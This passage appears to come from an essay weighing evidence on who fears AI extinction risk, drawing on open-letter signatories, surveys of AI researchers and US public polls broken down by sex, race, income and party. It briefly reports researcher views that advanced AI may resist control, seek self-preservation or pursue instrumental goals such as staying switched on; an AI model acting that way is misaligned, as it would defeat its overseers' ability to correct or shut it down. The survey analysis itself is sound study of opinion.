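Estimates for AI as a whole differ by nine points depending on whom the researchers counted and how. A nine-point gap between an ethics figure from one study and a safety figure from another could therefore arise even if the two communities were identical. Acuna and Liang's comparison and Tint's are more reliable because each applied one method to both groups.

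### The missing count of safety authors

There appears to be no published count of AI safety authors by gender or race. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which analyses 69,290 papers from ten venues, treats the general machine learning and NLP conferences as the place where most peer-reviewed technical safety work is published. A researcher counting authors would therefore first have to identify the safety papers in those proceedings.

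Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already done much of the sorting and released their collections of safety and ethics papers, so anyone could now apply the same method to both groups of authors. Without such a count, comparisons of the two research communities have to set a small volunteer survey of alignment researchers against guesses about the names of ethics authors.

### Who signed the open letters

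Open letters warning about advanced AI have public lists of signatories. The three best known date from March 2023, May 2023 and October 2025, and none appears to have a published demographic breakdown.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, shows 31,810 signatures on the letter's page. *Why They're Worried* (2023), by Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the number at over 50,000 within two months. The institute filters out spam and duplicates and vets names before publishing them, which may explain the difference.

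To find out why people had signed, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, including nearly all those linked to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, or to get regulators and the public to pay attention.

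Many of their worries were about present harms, such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some also feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

The study was coursework, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not reply, so it can't show what share of all signatories feared extinction. It does show that a signature is a poor measure of that fear. Even a perfect count of the signatories by race and sex would include people whose main concern was the damage AI was already doing.

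The extinction statement of May 2023 is a better test of belief, because its single sentence names the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* displays 50 signatories first, with famous scientists and company heads at the top. Only one of the first ten is a woman, the computer scientist Dawn Song, but at least 12 of the 50 are women, so the proportion of women depends on how many names are counted. The 50 are also not a random sample of everyone who signed. The 50 include Marian Rogers Croak, who led Google's work on responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped compare the safety and ethics literatures.

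In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, citing five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The variety among prominent supporters is weak evidence about the sex or race of the other signatories, and people can support the ban for reasons other than fear of extinction.

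### Why famous names are a poor sample

Most people know these letters through a handful of names. More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter when Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune, and he opened with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with a prince and a pioneer of AI. Journalists reasonably choose people their readers recognise, but famous people tend to be wealthier, older and more senior, and the senior ranks of computing are heavily male.

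Organisers choose which signatories to highlight before journalists do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights heads of AI companies, writers of standard textbooks and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Struckman and Kupiec noted that the public had heard the opinions of only a few signatories of the pause letter, such as Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, although hundreds of researchers had signed before its release.

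Even without this selection, a few names would be weak evidence. About one in seven random samples of ten people from a list that is 30 per cent women would contain at most one woman.

The leaders of both communities differ from the other members. Hinton is an emeritus professor, while most of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 were under 30. On the ethics side, Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender are women, and two Black women, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, wrote one of the field's best-known papers, a 2018 study of bias in commercial face-analysis software. But Acuna and Liang estimated that about two-thirds of authors at the field's main conferences were men and only about three per cent were Black. Judging the two communities by their leaders would greatly overstate the difference in their shares of women.

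## Surveys of AI researchers

Most AI researchers belong to neither the safety community nor the ethics community. Counting names doesn't show what they think, but surveys of the whole field can. The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, about three per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, at least half put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at five per cent or more.

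### What researchers name first

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran the larger survey in summer 2024 and published it in March 2026. They gathered 43,325 AI papers posted since 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review, and invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors, out of the papers' 165,226, to take part without payment. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people (4.3 per cent of those invited) who finished and had ticked a consent box.

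The sample includes social scientists who study AI and people from other sciences who only apply it. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and about one in six worked in a low- or middle-income country, though the questionnaire was available only in English. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

Along with multiple-choice questions, the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something. The researchers then sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, and could put one answer into as many as three. These are some of the results:

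| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people named existential risk and about 167 named bias. At least 92 per cent named neither, so the main worry of most researchers is not the one either community is best known for. Many of them still chose a present harm, such as misinformation or lost jobs. Other answers are hard to classify. "Malicious use" could mean anything from a scam to an engineered virus, and one respondent in that category reported fearing people who exploit fairly stupid AI, but not a superintelligence going rogue.

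The 3.4 per cent depends on how the researchers divided the categories. They counted alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment separately from existential risk, although one answer under disempowerment predicted that humans would eventually lose power as AI became more capable and general. Many people in AI safety would call that an existential risk. Together, the four categories would make up between 4.0 per cent, if the answers overlapped as much as possible, and 10.4 per cent, if none overlapped. Some of the added answers don't belong in a count of existential risk. One respondent under alignment and control worried about people making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share our interests, which could describe software in use today.

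The definition of present harms should be widened in the same way. Bias, privacy, inequality and irresponsible deployment are all standard subjects in AI ethics, and together they come to at most 15.3 per cent. With both definitions widened, existential risk is probably still the less common concern, but it no longer looks like a fringe one.

Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of this coding herself and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She reads the results as a corrective to talk of extinction, but adds that the three per cent figure does not capture all of the concern, because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

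### What the missing answers could change

Fewer than one in ten of the people invited started the questionnaire, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that those who did are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. The 3.4 per cent figure may therefore be inaccurate, though it is unclear by how much.

If researchers who would name existential risk were twice as likely to reply as others, the survey's figure of 3.4 per cent would correspond to a true share of only 1.7 per cent. In a population of 10,000 researchers, 173 would name existential risk, and about 14 of them would reply at a response rate of 8 per cent. About 393 of the others would reply at a rate of 4 per cent, so the 14 would make up 3.4 per cent of the 407 responses.

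In general, if *s* is the share in the survey and *r* is how readily the worried answer compared with everyone else, then

true share = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

If the worried were twice as likely to answer as other people, the true share would be 1.7 per cent, and if they were half as likely, it would be 6.6 per cent. They would have to be about one-seventh as likely to answer for the true share to reach 20 per cent, and one twenty-eighth as likely for it to reach half. Non-response could therefore easily double or halve the figure, but it is very unlikely that a majority are worried.

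The direction of the error is unknown. People who fear extinction may be keen to say so, but the survey came from UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation, which may have appealed more to researchers interested in AI's social effects.

### The chance of extinction

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for probabilities instead. Grace leads the survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. The team paid $50 for a completed survey and described its subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk wouldn't affect whether they responded.

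All respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each was later asked one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
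|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly, for example in human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers are not quite consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. The numbers are better evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously than of how likely they think it is.

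The results still hold up under the test applied to the UCL survey. If people who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to respond as others, they would make up 31 per cent of the field, rather than the 47 per cent in the table.

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Ranked by the share who called them an extreme concern, biased AI making injustice worse came sixth, and a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. The two communities' main concerns therefore ranked next to each other when researchers could rate each scenario freely.

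Another result suggests that researchers don't draw a sharp line between AI safety research and work on bias. The team asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and for half of the respondents the question listed finding and reducing bias in AI models as an extra example of such research. The added example made no difference to the answers. Across both groups, 70 per cent wanted a higher priority.

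### The dispute over framing

When the results made headlines in January 2024, several researchers objected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He said many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He called the extinction questions baseless speculation because they didn't specify how AI would kill everyone, and he thought such talk drew attention away from more urgent problems.

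Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question that everyone received, but it can't explain the result. The three questions about extinction concern future AI advances without that assumption, and their medians are just as high or higher. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, because a vague question lets each person imagine a different disaster. Grace has since acknowledged that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much for other terrible outcomes.

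Scientific American also reported a complaint from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that the team had left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. Those two conferences accounted for fewer than three per cent of the papers in Acuna and Liang's collection, so the median would have stayed at about five per cent even if all their authors had been surveyed and had put the risk at zero. The omission matters more for anyone comparing ethics researchers with the rest of the field, because the survey included too few of them.

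Funding was another issue, because AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, which also paid for this survey. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents to reduce bias. She also pointed out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

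Her best argument is that if people worried about extinction were overrepresented among the respondents, leaving them out should lower the result. When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median was still five per cent. People who had barely considered the subject seem unlikely to have taken the survey to make a point about it.

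A deeper problem is that such numbers may mean little. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues discuss, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, such as dying from lightning. Grace doubts that the effect is common and notes that AI researchers have more practice with numbers. She also thinks that someone who really meant 0.0001 per cent would have typed zero or one rather than five.

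Grace also criticises the UCL survey, mainly for its low response rate. UCL's figure of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. Only about five per cent of the people UCL invited finished it, compared with about 14 per cent for AI Impacts. The UCL team objects that asking experts for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides their uncertainty.

Both teams take a position on what their results should mean. O'Donovan and colleagues urge policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Grace thinks the five per cent figure refutes the idea that nobody in AI is worried about extinction.

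### How both results can be true

O'Donovan and colleagues measured salience by asking researchers for their greatest worry, while Grace and colleagues measured belief by asking how likely AI was to destroy humanity. A researcher who thinks there is a five per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity and a 95 per cent chance that it will flood the internet with lies may well name misinformation as her greatest worry. If every researcher thought and answered as she does, O'Donovan's team would have found nobody who named existential risk, and Grace's team would have found a median of five per cent.

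Other answers to Grace's survey fit this explanation. The team summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Grace has said that researchers seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction.

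A five per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, which by that measure outweighs almost every other worry. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries this way, or don't put much weight on their own estimates. The second explanation is quite plausible, since only about one in ten of Grace's respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans.

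The surveys differ in other ways. Grace's respondents had published at leading venues, while UCL contacted a much wider group. Grace's questions also cover permanent disempowerment, which UCL counted separately. These differences may explain some of the gap, but asking "what worries you most?" instead of "how likely?" is probably enough to produce it.

### Men and women in the same field

The clearest gender difference in the UCL survey concerns bias, which eight per cent of women and four per cent of men named as their greatest worry. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, even with so many categories compared. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected marginalised groups to have different priorities, based on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they notice.

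Most of the people who named bias were still men. Of every 1,000 respondents, about 180 were women and 810 were men, so about 14 women and 32 men would have named it. That makes the group 31 per cent female, close to the 32 per cent that Acuna and Liang estimated for authors at the ethics conferences. The match may be a coincidence, but if women are twice as likely as men to care most about a subject, a field that is less than one-fifth female can produce a speciality that is nearly one-third female.

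The UCL team mention no such difference between men and women for existential risk. About 670 women answered the question, enough for a gap of one and a half percentage points to be statistically significant. If men had been several times as likely as women to name existential risk, the difference would almost certainly have shown up, but a smaller one might not have.

An older survey suggests that women in the field are more concerned about AI's problems in general. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues. Men gave lower scores than other respondents across these issues, which included bias in hiring and criminal justice as well as failures of critical AI systems and keeping AI safe and aligned with human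 values. If women's concern about some issues had come at the expense of others, they would have scored some higher than men did and others lower.

However, 91 per cent of the respondents were men, and each person rated only five issues, so fewer than 20 women would have rated any given issue. The pattern across all 13 issues is more reliable than the result for any single one.

Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes from advanced AI, both good and bad. This is the best evidence in these surveys that men in AI research are more inclined to expect catastrophe, but the team didn't publish median extinction estimates by gender, so the size of the difference is unknown. The finding doesn't conflict with the 2019 results, because a person can think AI needs careful management without expecting an extreme outcome.

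Estimates of the share of women among AI researchers differ between surveys. Around one in ten authors at the six venues Grace surveyed were women, compared with 18 per cent of respondents to UCL's survey of a wider field. Women were less likely than men to answer Grace's survey, and if the same was true of UCL's, the real share in that wider field might be about a quarter. About one in ten of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 were women, which is similar to the share at Grace's venues but lower than either figure for the wider field.

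Pew Research Center (2025) found a much wider gender gap in general optimism. It surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it identified from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among them, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Men were also more likely to say they were more excited than concerned about AI (53 per cent against 30) and that it would benefit them personally (81 per cent against 64).

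Among American adults in general, 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women expected a positive effect. The gap between male and female experts was larger in percentage points, but in both groups men were nearly twice as likely as women to be positive. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public.

Some of the gap may come from the kind of work people do. Pew sampled from conferences on ethics, identity and social science as well as technical ones. If women were more common at the non-technical conferences, a difference between disciplines would look like one between the sexes. The questions also can't show which danger women had in mind, because a person can be pessimistic about AI because of bias, unemployment or extinction.

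### Region and employer

Like the UCL team, Grace and colleagues report no results by race, but they do report results by where respondents took their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with five per cent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. This counts against the claim that mainly white people fear extinction. But on the other question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was five per cent in every region, and place of study is a poor substitute for race.

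The results by employer are more consistent. In Grace's survey, the median estimate for extinction was five per cent in both universities and industry. Karanam reports that the share of UCL's respondents who named existential risk was also about the same in both. Ordinary researchers in companies therefore seem no more worried about extinction than academics, despite the complaint from *Nature*'s editors about company executives and technologists. However, these surveys provide little evidence about executives, who make most of the public statements.

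### Beliefs about the technology

Researchers' worries about AI seem to depend more on their beliefs about the technology than on where they work. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human abilities, is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Five per cent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with one per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for two per cent of those who agreed and 10 per cent of those who disagreed.

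Unsurprisingly, people who doubt AGI will ever arrive don't worry about it. But believing it will arrive is far from sufficient to cause that worry, since about 95 per cent of believers named something else. Believers were also more likely than non-believers to name privacy, a present harm (five per cent compared with two per cent).

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

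The clusters are tendencies, and many people held views from both. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about five per cent of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already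 worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed.

Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship, which also funded the study. Field collected no personal information, so his results can't show whether the two outlooks differ by sex or race.

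A larger study found little sign of two camps. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer in similar ways. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, the largest group (41 per cent) saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29 per cent had an ambiguous view, 21 per cent were positive and fewer than 10 per cent were sceptical. These groups don't separate concern about extinction from concern about present harms, but they suggest that a survey that makes scientists choose between hope and fear will misrepresent many of them.

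### Newer evidence

All of these researchers answered before the large AI advances of 2025 and 2026, and no comparable survey from 2026 appears to have been published. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a smaller study, mainly illustrates how strong self-selection can be. The organisers of a talk at Harvard in March asked the audience a version of Grace's extinction question. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with five per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI, but it can't separate these causes. The audience also wasn't a sample of AI researchers.

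Faster progress doesn't necessarily make researchers more afraid. Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys came before and after the release of ChatGPT. Between the two, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at five per cent, the same as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14 to nine per cent.

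## Polls of the general public

The debate about extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

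Polls of Americans can test the stereotype outside the professional communities. If white, well-off men are especially prone to fear existential risk from AI, they should also be overrepresented among members of the public who report that fear.

### How many people are worried

Three polls asked about the end of humanity soon after the alarm began. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the first, in which the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. The third poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, followed in October, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives its results.

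| Poll | Question | All who saw some danger | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% (at least moderate) | 37% (significant or almost certain) |
| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% (very or somewhat) | 38% (very) |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Is there a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | – | 33% (high risk) |

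The headline figures range from 33 to 73 per cent, mostly because the polls differed in how much a respondent had to believe to be counted. The shares giving the stronger answers are within five points of each other. After the alarm, somewhat more than a third of American adults seem to have taken the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third agreed less strongly.

It is harder to say how much of this was new. YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and their answers have hardly changed despite three years of rapid progress in AI. In April 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults who answered YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, and 45 per cent in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens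 conducted between 31 March and 2 April.

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is much higher, but its question asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which more people can agree with. On a question Quinnipiac repeated word for word, 55 per cent of Americans in March and 53 per cent in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The alarm evidently did not make people more negative about AI in general. Opinion had worsened before March, since only 44 per cent gave that answer in Quinnipiac University Poll (2025).

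### Sex, race, age and income

The Express Tribune reported, without giving figures, that concern in the Politico poll was shared across gender and age groups. The Blaze, a conservative news site, complained in *Poll* (2026) that breakdowns by age, gender and wealth were missing. Its reporters asked Politico for them but had no reply by their deadline.

Two YouGov polls taken before September provide more detailed tables. The spring 2026 poll also asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, which measures general pessimism about AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 citizens picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16 per cent included robots or AI. That question comes closer to measuring a belief about extinction.

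| Group | Expect AI to affect society negatively (2026) | Put AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 50% | 17% |
| White | 48% | 16% |
| Black | 30% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 20% |
| Aged 18–29 | 44% | 21% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 11% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 47% | 15% |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 37% | 21% |
| Democrats | 51% | 12% |
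| Republicans | 41% | 18% |

The demographic patterns differ between the two columns. Women are clearly more pessimistic about AI than men, but they are no more likely to name it as a cause of extinction. Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans but named AI less often, partly because respondents could pick only three causes. Among Democrats, 56 per cent picked climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

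Most of the gaps in the second column are also small enough to be due to chance. The ten-point difference between the youngest and oldest adults probably isn't, and this group resembles the activists, who tend to be young, only in age. The six-point difference by income is also in the direction of the stereotype, but it could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

Other polls also find that women worry more about AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men were very concerned about AI in March 2026. Rethink Priorities, which also runs the EA Survey, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. Its public polling found women more inclined than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of regulation and of a pause in AI research. These findings count against the idea that women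 stay out of AI safety because they don't share its worries, since a pause is one of the best-known demands of people who fear extinction.

The evidence on income mostly contradicts the stereotype. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 60 per cent of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59 per cent of those in households earning under $50,000 expected more harm. Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters a question closer to existential risk between 28 February and 2 March 2026. Overall, 52 per cent said they were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 59 per cent of those with household incomes below $50,000.

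Familiarity with AI may matter more than money. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Frequent users tend to be younger, which may explain part of the gap. Working in technology seems to make little difference. In early 2026, 43 per cent of Americans who had ever worked in the industry told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, as did 41 per cent of Americans overall.

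All these differences are small compared with the variation within each group. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, asked Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI. Demographic traits together explained only eight per cent of the variation in how concerned people were, according to a technical report by Travis M. Using those traits to guess each person's score would reduce the typical error by only about four per cent compared with guessing the average for everyone. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern, and political alignment had no significant effect overall. The traits so prominent among alignment researchers are therefore weak predictors of concern among the public.

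### The white male effect

Since the 1990s, researchers studying risk perception have found that white men in the United States rate many hazards, from nuclear power to pesticides, as less serious than white women and people of colour do. They call this the white male effect. One explanation is that white men have had more control over hazardous technologies and gained more from them. Another is that a minority of white men, who trust the authorities and see little danger in almost anything, pull the average down.

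If the effect holds for AI, white men should be the least worried about extinction. Kate Crawford suggested the opposite in her essay, that affluent white men fear a superior machine because they face so few other threats. Public polls can help decide between the two, but a proper test needs figures for white men, and the tables above give sex and race only separately.

The prediction is half right about general pessimism. Men are less pessimistic than women, as predicted, but white Americans are more pessimistic than Black Americans, by 48 per cent to 30, a gap too large to be due to chance. In YouGov's 2025 poll, Black respondents were also more likely than white respondents to feel positive about AI, by 37 per cent to 23. In spring 2026, 51 per cent of white respondents wanted much more regulation of AI, compared with 30 per cent of Black respondents and 56 per cent of Hispanic respondents.

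White men could still be the least pessimistic group if white women were extremely pessimistic, but this is unlikely. If white respondents were evenly divided by sex, about 66 per cent of white women would have to be pessimistic for white men to be no more pessimistic than Black respondents. This is 16 points higher than the figure for women as a whole.

The results on extinction itself are closer to no pattern than to either prediction. In the 2025 poll, White and Black respondents named AI as a likely cause of extinction at almost the same rate, and so did men and women. But the poll had only 145 Black respondents, so it could have missed a real gap of eight or nine points between Black and White respondents. Two other results weakly support the white male effect. In YouGov's large poll of April 2023, Black respondents appeared somewhat more concerned than others about the end of the human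 race, and in Fox's poll 58 per cent of Hispanic voters feared that AI would take control, six points more than among all voters.

Black Americans may therefore like AI more than white Americans do while fearing extinction from it at least as much. A person can find a chatbot useful and still think its successors might be dangerous. Overall, the polls don't support either prediction well, but they support Crawford's less, because none of them shows white people or men to be clearly more afraid of extinction than everyone else.

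### Left and right

Party leaning is the least stable trait of the people most worried about AI as a threat to humanity. They leaned slightly to the right in 2023 but to the left by autumn 2026.

| Poll | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | AI poses risks to civilisation | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
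| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% (Democrats) | 37% (Republicans) |
| Fox News, February–March 2026 | Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans | – | 58% (Republicans) |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
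| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 40% (Democrats) | 24% (Republicans) |

Business Insider reported the first of these polls. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives come from its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

In Fox's poll, concern was highest among very conservative voters (63 per cent) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61 per cent). YouGov's September figures, from six months later, look like the reverse, but the questions differ too much to conclude that the parties swapped places. Fox asked about AI taking control, which can happen without anyone dying, and counted only the "extremely" and "very" concerned. YouGov asked about the end of humanity and counted the "somewhat" concerned as well.

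The wording alone may change the result. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), conducted from 18 February to 1 March, found Democrats more worried than Republicans by nine points. It overlapped with the Fox poll, so events between the two are unlikely to explain the difference. YouGov's question was about "a technology" in general, so a Democrat thinking of nuclear weapons could have answered yes. The samples also differed, with Fox surveying registered voters and YouGov drawing on its own online panel.

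YouGov's comparison with its own 2023 results is better evidence, because one pollster is tracking the same outcome over time. Concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals, far more than sampling error would normally produce in a large subgroup. Among conservatives it fell by one point, which is effectively no change. Liberals therefore overtook conservatives because their own concern grew, not because conservatives became less worried.

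Much of the movement probably began before Coxon resigned. The clearest record is Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which reports answers to an identically worded question asked every year. In 2021, 31 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. By June 2026, three months before the alarm, the figures were 56 and 49 per cent. Since 2023, concern had risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats, very close to the rise YouGov found in liberals' fear of extinction, and had fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

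Pew asked about daily life, not extinction, so the similarity could be a coincidence. But the similarity would make sense if many liberals had come to dislike AI for ordinary reasons and then found its worst possible outcome easier to believe. Political leaders may have widened the gap. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and people often adopt the views of politicians they trust. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

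Even so, the parties overlap a great deal. In the Politico poll, the same share of Harris and Trump voters, 17 per cent, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed mostly in the next category down, where 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters called the risk significant. Republicans can also fear AI while approving of it. In March, 58 per cent of them told Fox News they feared AI would take control, and in a later Fox poll 53 per cent had a favourable opinion of it.

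Effective altruists lean heavily to the left, so the worried public now resembles them politically more than it did in 2023. But this profile changed within three years, so it is unlikely to reflect a fixed link between a kind of person and a fear of extinction.

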